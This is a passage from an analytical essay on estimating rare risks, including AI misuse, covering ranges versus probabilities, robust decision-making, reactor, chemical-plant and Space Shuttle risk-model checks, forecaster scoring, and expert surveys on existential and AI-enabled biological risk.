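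Lohn calls the strange and varied results "an important shortcoming". He also concedes that belief and plausibility are as hard to get from experts as probabilities, because all three quantify what nobody can know. Probabilities might be more accurate because analysts have had more practice with them, but it may sometimes be easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. He mainly argues that the extra numbers help people think and communicate about risk, whether or not they are more accurate.

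Most risk analysts have not taken up these methods. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) reports that many are sceptical and some argue strongly against them. A common objection is that the numbers lack a clear meaning. If you say an event has a probability of 0.3, you can explain that you would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens. It is harder to say what a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.8 commit you to.

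### One probability and the evidence behind it

A more modest proposal keeps the probability and describes the knowledge it rests on. Flage and colleagues write a probability as P(A|K), where A is the event and K the background knowledge. P(A|K) can be the same whether K consists of good models and plentiful data or mostly of strong assumptions. They think this matters most when one person makes the estimate and another acts on it. An analyst who also makes the decision knows how shaky the figure is, but a minister who reads it in a report doesn't. In Aven's *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, food counts as safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge supporting that probability is strong enough.

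A confidence rating can affect a decision. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that Hayden had no doubt the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but he reported this judgment with "low confidence" because he couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, which low confidence made hard to show, and decided not to strike. He might have decided differently if Hayden had given him only a probability of 95%.

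In standard decision theory, the quality of the evidence shouldn't matter once someone has settled on a probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that it matters ethically, because many people think a government should not harm anyone without concrete grounds, however likely the government thinks the threat is. Narayanan and Kapoor demand similar grounds for restrictions on AI. A rating of the evidence would let officials say openly that they think a danger is likely but can't yet prove it.

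Risk analysts seem to like ratings. When Thekdi and Aven (2025) asked them to compare ways of describing a risk, they judged descriptions that covered uncertainty and the strength of knowledge more appropriate than probabilities alone. This shows what analysts prefer, but not whether ratings improve decisions. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate on how well ratings work in such national reports. A rating is usually a word, so Kent's problem applies here too, and one analyst's "moderate" may be another's "weak". There is also no agreed way to compare a 1% risk based on weak evidence with a 0.5% risk based on strong evidence.

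In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One put the chance at 95%, most at about 80%, and a few as low as 30% or 40%. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), Friedman and Zeckhauser say they think the advisers should have given him one combined figure and told him separately how far new information might shift it, which they call its responsiveness.

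They imagine two reports that both put the chance that bin Laden is at the suspected location at 70%. In the first, the analysts have exhausted their sources, and a month from now their estimate will be 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second, there is a 15% chance that the analysts will learn within a month that he is not there, a 35% chance that they will learn that he is, and a 50% chance that their estimate will stay the same. The president has much more reason to wait after the second report.

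This would suit AI misuse well, because companies can run trials. The analyst in the chatbot example, who gave a 60% chance that chatbots help novices, could add that the planned trial has a 52% chance of raising that figure to 92% and a 48% chance of lowering it to 25%. Directors could then judge whether to wait for the result. No such trial exists for the number of people who will attempt a biological attack, so an honest analyst would say that the estimate is unlikely to move.

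Friedman and Zeckhauser disagree with people who prefer ranges, arguing that a range always implies a single figure. On their view, someone who is told "40% to 80%" and has no reason to favour any part of that range should act as though the chance were 60%. They believe that Obama settled on about 50%, which was lower than the 69% they get by averaging four of the estimates. *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this reading of his remark and argues that Obama meant he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

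The argument from midpoints is weaker for rare events. Suppose an analyst puts the annual chance of an attack between 0.01% and 10%. The ordinary midpoint is about 5%, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.3%. If a safeguard breaks even at 1%, it is worth buying at the first midpoint but not at the second. Rasmussen's team had to make the same arbitrary choice for the control rods. A range this wide doesn't imply a single figure without an assumption about which parts of it are more likely.

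### A gain that a person could refuse

A fundamental objection to ranges comes from decision theory. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Giving an exact probability that the next item is toothpaste seems silly, and many philosophers would allow a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga asks how someone with that range should act.

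Suppose your range for rain tomorrow is also 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession, and you know in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather. If p is the chance of rain:

*expected gain from bet A = 15 − 25p*

*expected gain from bet B = 25p − 10*

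Suppose bet A pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, while bet B pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5. Anyone with an exact probability p for the event will want at least one of the bets, because A is attractive when p is below 60% and B when p is above 40%. For someone who gives only a range of 10% to 80%, A's expected value is anywhere from −$5 to $12.50 and B's is anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. Many decision rules for ranges treat each bet as optional, so they allow that person to refuse both and give up the guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

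Elga considers several repairs and rejects them. You could use the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then the rest of the range has no effect on your decisions. You could narrow the range to 60% to 80% after refusing A, which would lead you to accept B, but refusing a bet gives you no evidence about the weather. Or you could require your second choice to fit your first. Elga objects that B pays the same whether or not anyone offered you A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

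The philosopher James Joyce defends ranges on other grounds, calling them "the proper response to unspecific evidence" in a passage that Elga quotes. On this view, a person who picks 45% for the toothpaste claims to know something that the evidence doesn't show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no good decision rule existed, a range could still correctly describe what someone believes. It compares the range to a committee whose members each hold an exact probability and may disagree about what to do. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people who hold ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

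In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the objection does not apply to one rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected gain across the range is highest. You can foresee that once you have taken A, taking B as well guarantees $5, so you take both. But the same rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be awkward for an agency deciding whether to commission a trial. Lennertz explores another response in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, which is to accept an exact figure when making a decision while continuing to believe only the range.

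A practical decision-maker can answer the objection fairly easily. Taking both bets is better than taking neither under every probability in the range, so someone who compares whole plans won't refuse both. The risk of refusing both is greater for a government whose ministries approve or reject measures one at a time.

### When the range is too wide

If a safeguard breaks even at a 1% risk, bounds of 2% to 20% are enough to justify it, but bounds of 0.01% to 10% leave a company's directors unsure whether to adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this indecision as an advantage, since the evidence doesn't favour either choice, but the directors still have to choose.

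Flage and colleagues admit that experts may find it no easier to agree on bounds than on a single figure, but they are more hopeful when the experts disagree about only one input. If all the experts accept that 2% of attacks on hospitals succeed, but their estimates of the number of attempts range from 50 to 400 a year, they can at least agree on a range of one to eight successful attacks a year.

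Evidence can't improve a range that excludes nothing. If the chatbot trial finds that the chatbot helps, an analyst with a range of 10% to 60% moves to 47% to 92%. An analyst who starts with 0% to 100% stays there, because no result can move a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1, and the values between them still fill the whole range. Starting from 1% to 99% gives about 7% to 99.9%, which rules out some values. An analyst who wants to learn from a trial must therefore exclude some possibilities beforehand.

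### Choosing without agreeing on a probability

In robust decision-making, analysts start with a plan, run it through many models of the future, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again. They estimate how likely the remaining failures are only after this testing. The aim is a plan that does tolerably well across the models, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

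Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water for part of southern California. Climate models gave different projections of the region's rainfall, so the researchers tested the agency's long-term plan against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. The plan was most vulnerable if the climate became drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The agency could then consider remedies, such as using water more efficiently, without first settling on a probability of a drier climate.

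The same approach would work for the three advisers who put the annual chance of a $10 billion attack at 0.1%, 3% and 20%. Suppose the company can do nothing, pay $50 million a year for a basic safeguard that prevents half of all attacks, or pay $600 million a year for a full one that prevents 90%. The table shows the annual cost of each choice, including expected losses, in millions of dollars.

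| Choice | If the chance is 0.1% | If it is 3% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Basic safeguard | 55 | 200 | 1,050 |
| Full safeguard | 601 | 630 | 800 |

Doing nothing could cost the company $1.2 billion a year more than the best choice if the third adviser is right, and the full safeguard could cost $591 million more if the first is right. The basic safeguard is never more than $250 million worse than the best choice, so directors who wanted to limit their regret would buy it without deciding which adviser to believe.

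A fourth adviser who put the chance at 30% would change that. The basic safeguard could then cost $650 million more than the best choice, while the full safeguard would still cost at most $591 million more, making it the more robust option. The directors would have to decide whether 30% is a credible estimate. That is still a judgment about probability, but a narrower one than picking a best estimate between 0.1% and 30%.

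## Whether risk models agree with each other and with what happened

The credibility of an estimate like 30% depends partly on how well the method that produced it has performed. Engineers have applied quantitative risk analysis to reactors, chemical plants and spacecraft for about half a century, so there are now results to check. Several teams can analyse the same plant separately and compare their answers, and anyone can compare the number of accidents predicted with the number that happened.

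Rae and colleagues point out that comparing different teams' estimates can discredit a method but can't prove it accurate. If two teams' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one is off by a factor of 30 or more. If the teams agree, they may still have made the same mistake.

### Fifteen teams and one valve

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised four exercises on reactor safety. Their subjects were system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and the sequence of events in an accident (Poucet, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, 1991). In the common-cause failure exercise, ten teams worked on the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

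*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error. According to *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), one task was to estimate how likely staff at a German reactor were to make mistakes while following written test procedures. At first the teams could choose their own methods, and they divided up the work so differently that nobody could compare the answers.

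The organisers then named two mistakes, one of which was failing to notice a faulty check valve, but the estimates still varied widely. In the last round they defined a single mistake precisely and did every step of the analysis except assigning the numbers. The spread narrowed but remained considerable, partly because teams using the same handbook looked up different tables, or different rows of the same table. Even with the differences in modelling removed, many of the estimates in the exercise were several orders of magnitude apart. The teams that broke the work down in the most detail also tended to overlook the most important errors, which is evidence against the idea that more decomposition improves an estimate.

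Boring and colleagues criticise the exercise for comparing single figures without ranges, since some of the disagreements might have fallen within the teams' own margins of error. An earlier exercise on system reliability makes that less likely, because its teams did give ranges, and these were much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. The Lewis panel likewise complained that the ranges in the reactor safety study were too narrow.

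### Six sets of figures for one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) summarises the best-documented comparison, the ASSURANCE project of 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six European countries analysed the same ammonia store at a site supplying a fertiliser factory. The teams included a British regulator, a Norwegian-owned consultancy, several research institutes and the University of Bologna. All received the same documents and the same answers to their questions.

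Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would occur. Lauridsen and colleagues then asked them to recalculate using the same assumptions about things like pipe length and the number of deliveries. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for five of the accidents.

| Accident | Ratio at first | Ratio with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
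| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| A pressurised storage tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams' estimates for the pipe differed mostly because they had analysed different lengths of it, from 10 to 900 metres, and assumed different hours of use. One team assumed that it was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use. Lauridsen and colleagues accept some of the blame because they had described the accidents ambiguously. Once everyone analysed 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, the estimates nearly agreed.

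For the trucks, by contrast, one team split the failure of the unloading arm into four causes: a broken arm, a moving truck, a defective flange, and badly connected flanges. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result "exceptionally pessimistic", and without it the ratio falls from 14,000 to 40. Comparing the teams' estimates can't show whether this team guessed badly or was the only one to give enough weight to a truck moving while connected, and nobody compared any of the estimates with real accidents.

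In Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, estimates for the ship arm still differed by a factor of 600 after the teams adopted common assumptions. The disagreement about the truck's tank grew, because one team's new estimate was about 600 times its old one. Yet Lauridsen and colleagues say that common assumptions reduced the spread to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck arm.

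The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the steel vanished and all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. For a burst pressurised tank, a planner would have drawn a danger zone of 570 metres using one team's figures and 3,800 metres using another's.

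How much this matters depends on the decision. Dutch planners use a line on the map where a resident's annual chance of being killed is one in a million. The teams' estimates of its average distance from the plant differed by only a factor of two, from 820 to 1,676 metres. The teams also estimated how many people the plant might kill in a once-in-100,000-years accident, using an invented and deliberately dense population. Those estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, all above the Dutch limit of 10. A plant closer to the limit would have passed or failed depending on which team its owner hired.

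### Core melts, expected and observed

The reactor safety study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The commercial reactors that have melted since then are one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, where a tsunami knocked out the cooling. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives the record as three to five core-damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on how one counts Fukushima. Rather more than 400 reactors have run in most years since, with no further melts, so the world total is now a little over 20,000 reactor-years. In round numbers:

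*3 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year*

*5 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year*

Five reactors melted, so five is the right count for measuring how often reactors melt. A test of a predicted rate should usually count three, because the standard test assumes independent events and a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Treating those melts as three separate pieces of evidence would repeat the mistake about the control rods, this time to the disadvantage of the people who made the prediction.

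If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of seeing at least three of them is:

*1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)*

where λ is the number that the rate predicts. One melt per 20,000 reactor-years gives λ = 1 and a chance of 8%. The table applies the same method to other rates.

| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
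|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 (top of the study's range) | 5 | 88% | 56% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 (bottom of the range) | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1 in 440,000 |
| 1 in a million (the earlier poll of experts) | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 | 1 in 38 billion |

The one-in-a-million figure that regulators used before 1975 is wrong however the events are counted. The study's own estimate looks somewhat low if Fukushima counts as one event, and would be hard to defend if it counts as three. Both observed rates fall within the study's factor-of-five range, although the higher one is at its edge. That is better than the study's reputation would suggest, but it doesn't show that such a narrow range was justified, because large errors in opposite directions can roughly cancel out.

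The fairness of this test is also debatable. Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that nobody would have licensed in the United States. Without Chernobyl there were two accidents, and the study's rate gives a 26% chance of at least two. American reactors alone have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the same rate gives a 22% chance of at least one. A stricter critic could instead count more accidents, since *Exploring the limits* classes partial meltdowns at various nuclear facilities as lesser "incidents" and leaves them out of its count of three to five.

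Other work also suggests that such models underestimate risk. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* compares predicted losses with the recorded costs of nuclear accidents and finds the predicted frequencies of costly events too low by about two orders of magnitude. *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA* (2020) argues mathematically that probabilistic risk assessment generally underestimates risk when its assumptions don't match the way a plant runs, though an argument of this kind can show the direction of an error more easily than its size.

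The accident record from the entire history of nuclear power would almost certainly reveal a tenfold underestimate of the accident rate, but it could easily fail to reveal a fourfold one. Rejecting a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years at the usual 5% level would take four independent accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of seeing at least that many would be 99% if the true rate were one in 2,000, but only 57% if it were one in 5,000. The record is even weaker evidence about any particular plant, and the calculation assumes a constant rate, although operators changed their equipment and training after each accident.

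### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle gives a clearer result because the NASA managers' estimate of one loss in 100,000 flights was much further from the actual loss rate than the engineers' estimate of one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost, *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, which makes one loss in about 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in 1.1 million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

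The engineers' estimate may also have been too low. Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts applied their latest risk model to past flights and put the risk at roughly one in 10 for the early flights and about one in 90 for the last ones. If the model is right, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten in 1986, and the managers by a factor of 10,000.

The flights up to *Challenger* can't show whether the engineers or the later analysts were closer. If the risk per flight was one in 100, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 22%. If it was one in 10, the chance of losing no more than one was 27%, so a single loss is plausible under either estimate. The analysts also knew what had destroyed both shuttles, so their model included causes that an analyst in 1981 might have left out or thought unlikely.

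For the decision to launch, it hardly mattered whether the risk was one in 10 or one in 100, because at either rate NASA was likely to lose a crew within a few years if it flew as often as it planned. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched daily for 270 years and expected one loss.

### Whether the rankings hold up better

Defenders of quantitative risk analysis, including Apostolakis, base their case on its rankings rather than its totals. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) concludes from three case studies that such assessments don't in general meet its criteria for reliability and validity, but that they sometimes do, depending partly on their purpose.

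The ammonia plant study supports the defenders' view for the top-ranked accident. At first, four of the six teams rated failure of the ship-unloading arm as the most frequent accident. All six did when they used common assumptions, even though one team expected it once every 125 years and another once every 77,000 years. Every team would therefore have given the same advice to an owner who could afford only one repair.

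The lower rankings were less stable. All six teams originally placed a truck's tank bursting at the bottom, but after recalculating, one team ranked it fourth out of eleven.

The seventh team ranked the accidents by how many independent failures each required, without estimating frequencies. An accident that needed only one failure ranked as more likely than one that needed three, so the truck's tank bursting was among the most likely accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the team counted safeguards without asking how strong each one was. A thick steel tank is a single barrier, but it seldom bursts. This result is a problem for proposals to replace a numerical model with a list of safeguards, although it shows only that the six quantitative teams agreed with one another, not that they were right.

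Agreement with reality is a harder test, and in one small experiment the overall error rate was estimated better than the ranking of conditions by difficulty. Boring and colleagues describe how the psychologist Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under twelve combinations of pay, workload and information. The participants let a machine break down 2.9% of the time. One standard method for estimating human error had given 3.7%, and another had given 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on an adjustment, which are good estimates by the standards of the European exercises. But when judges ranked the twelve conditions by difficulty, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the results, where 1 would be perfect. The judges expected workload to matter most, but it mattered less than pay or information.

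The judges weren't experts in the methods or the task, so the experiment is at most weak evidence against professional analysts. It does show that a ranking can be wrong even when the total is nearly right.

A ranking also has to lead to repairs, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The faulty check valve that the reactor safety study identified is a good example. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked American operators to search their plants for weak points. The operators, mostly using probabilistic risk assessment, identified several hundred possible improvements. European teams later compared ways of choosing which reactor pipes to inspect and found that the probabilistic methods picked out important sections that other methods left out. The methods produced slightly different rankings, but the differences had little effect on the calculated risk.

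Regulators also used the method in licensing. After Three Mile Island, companies applying to operate reactors submitted reliability studies of their backup water systems. *A Comparative Assessment of Selected PWR Auxiliary Feedwater System Reliability Analyses*, by Youngblood, Fresco and colleagues, reviewed some of these studies. At NASA, by contrast, the retrospective analysis found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and then dropped after each of the two accidents, because the programme fixed the main causes only after the accidents.

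It is much harder to show that repairs prompted by a model prevented any accidents. Engineers usually report the benefit as a fall in the calculated core-melt frequency, but that figure comes from the same kind of model and is subject to the same errors. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melt. At 95% confidence, that record rules out rates above about one melt per 1,500 reactor-years. It can't show whether the repairs lowered the rate unless the earlier rate was much higher than the reactor safety study estimated.

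## Whether anyone's skill at estimating rare events can be tested

Estimates of AI misuse depend heavily on judgment, so another way to check them is to look at how well the forecasters do on questions that are settled within a year or two. A government might reasonably prefer estimates from those who do well. Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that a good record on such questions is no evidence of skill at estimating rare events.

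### Scoring a probability

A dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance, so a fair test has to add up results over many questions. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. One of the most common is the log score:

*score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)*

The forecaster who said 70% scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it rains and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better, and only someone who was both certain and right gets zero.

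Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so can expect a log score of −0.61. Saying 90% would lower that to −0.76, and saying 50% would lower it to −0.69. A rule that set the score equal to the probability given to the outcome would not be proper, because the same forecaster would average 0.58 by saying 70% and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of rain. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) lists two uses for scoring rules: to encourage careful and honest answers and to measure how good the answers were.

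### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to answer around a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of the better score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare dangers.

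Their footnote gives only orders of magnitude, and it is worth working the sum in full. F and G differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability, p, is below 1%. On one of those, F's expected lead is:

*p × ln(p ÷ 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.99)*

This is about 0.01 when p is close to zero and disappears as p approaches 1%. Averaged over all the questions, including the 99% on which the two give the same answer, it comes to:

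*average lead = 0.01² ÷ 4 = 0.000025 per question*

Luck easily swamps a lead that small. A single log score has a standard deviation of 0.5 in this example, 20,000 times the lead. In the thought experiment F and G answer different questions, so each has separate luck, and the variance of the gap between them is 0.5 per question. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 standard errors:

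*questions needed = 1.645² × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 2.2 billion*

So Narayanan and Kapoor's figure was, if anything, too low. But there is no good reason to give the two forecasters different questions. If they answer the same ones, they tie on 99% of them and share most of their luck on the rest. The variance of the gap drops from 0.5 to about 0.000025:

*questions needed = 1.645² × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 110,000*

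Only about 1,100 of those questions have true probabilities below 1%, and the others contribute nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a test using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), would take about a trillion questions. With shared questions, it takes about 80,000. Most of the difficulty they found comes from the design of the test.

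### Three hundred events at 1%

A simpler test needs no second forecaster. Take all the events to which somebody gave a 1% chance. If there are 300 and none of them happens, either the forecaster was unlucky or 1% was too high:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

Someone who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million would fail a calibration test at the usual 95% level after about 300 such forecasts. Smaller probabilities take more forecasts to test. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million takes about 30,000, because the chance of seeing no events in that many is 5% if the true probability is one in 10,000 and 97% if it is one in a million.

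A security firm could feasibly ask forecasters to estimate the chance that each of 300 named hospitals will lose its records this year. But a flaw in software that all the hospitals use could hit dozens of them at once, so the results would provide much less evidence about the forecasters' skill than 300 unrelated events would.

Scoring rules penalize the opposite error, underestimating the risk, much more heavily. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Someone who says one in a million loses 9.2 points more than someone who says 1% when the event occurs, and gains only 0.01 each time it doesn't, so one occurrence cancels the gains from about 900 cases where nothing happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pushes uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an attack is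 equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000. The best report under the log score is the average, about 0.5%, which is fifty times the lower value. A company deciding whether to pay for a safeguard should use the same average, because its expected loss depends on it, so reporting the average isn't really a bias.

These calculations apply only if the test questions resemble the event of interest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to take the alien forecast more seriously. Similarly, we can learn a good deal about someone's judgment of ransomware from 300 hospital forecasts, but very little about their judgment of engineered pandemics.

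Statisticians who study extreme outcomes face part of the same problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) accepts that proper scores can rank forecasters but argues that extreme events call for additional tools. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that testing forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score. Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened would not solve this, because it would reward anyone who always predicts disaster.

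### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to test forecasters on questions of this kind is the 2022 tournament in which AI experts and trained forecasters disagreed about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or other relevant fields, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on questions whose answers became known within about two years.

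Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI varied much more among individuals than between the groups' medians, which were 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave figures close to zero. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

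Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

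The format may be partly to blame. According to comments under the Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another comment quotes a finding that the people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. This is a bigger obstacle to testing, because if two camps give the same answers to every question that can be checked soon, scoring those answers can't show which camp forecasts better.

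Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a technique called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the technique produced good forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it depends on people getting closer to the truth when they try harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this happens with forecasts of extinction. In any repeat of the tournament, participants could also just copy the published medians.

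The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the same sample saw examples of low probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. An employee of the Institute thought the change would affect experts and superforecasters less, because experts had settled views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for the whole difference between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

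### What the first results showed

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups of forecasters had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
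|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, the experts would lead by about 4.2 on the log score, meaning they gave the combination 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the results all reflect faster progress in AI than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than four. By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as they actually captured.

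Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

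The Institute attributes the formulas' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen. A forecaster can easily look accurate on such questions by predicting "no change", which is the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. If someone had given each of the 38 events a 1% chance, it would have been unremarkable for none to happen, since the probability of that is 68%.

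The organisers had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters held different views about long-term danger, but they found no correlation between accuracy and those views. Neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters can yet cite their record as evidence of better judgment. The result doesn't show that both groups judge extinction risk equally well, because the sample of questions was small and most were unlike extinction. The next large group of questions is due to resolve in 2030.

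### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Institute's later work concerns misuse more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. They then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI models had reached various capabilities by early 2026. These were the median expert's answers:

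| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row were measures to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. A government that saw only the 0.3% baseline would not have known this.

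The figures also allow a check on consistency. A person's overall estimate has to be an average of the estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely the capability is:

*0.3% = P × 1.5% + (1 − P) × risk without the capability*

P could be at most 20%, even if the risk without the capability were zero. Someone who gave both median answers must therefore have thought that AI would probably not match the virologists by early 2026. The group's medians need not fit together in this way, because they may come from different people, but most participants did expect AI to take until after 2030 to match the virologists.

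It had happened by April 2025, only months after the survey. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists, and o3 matched the best team. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their specialities.

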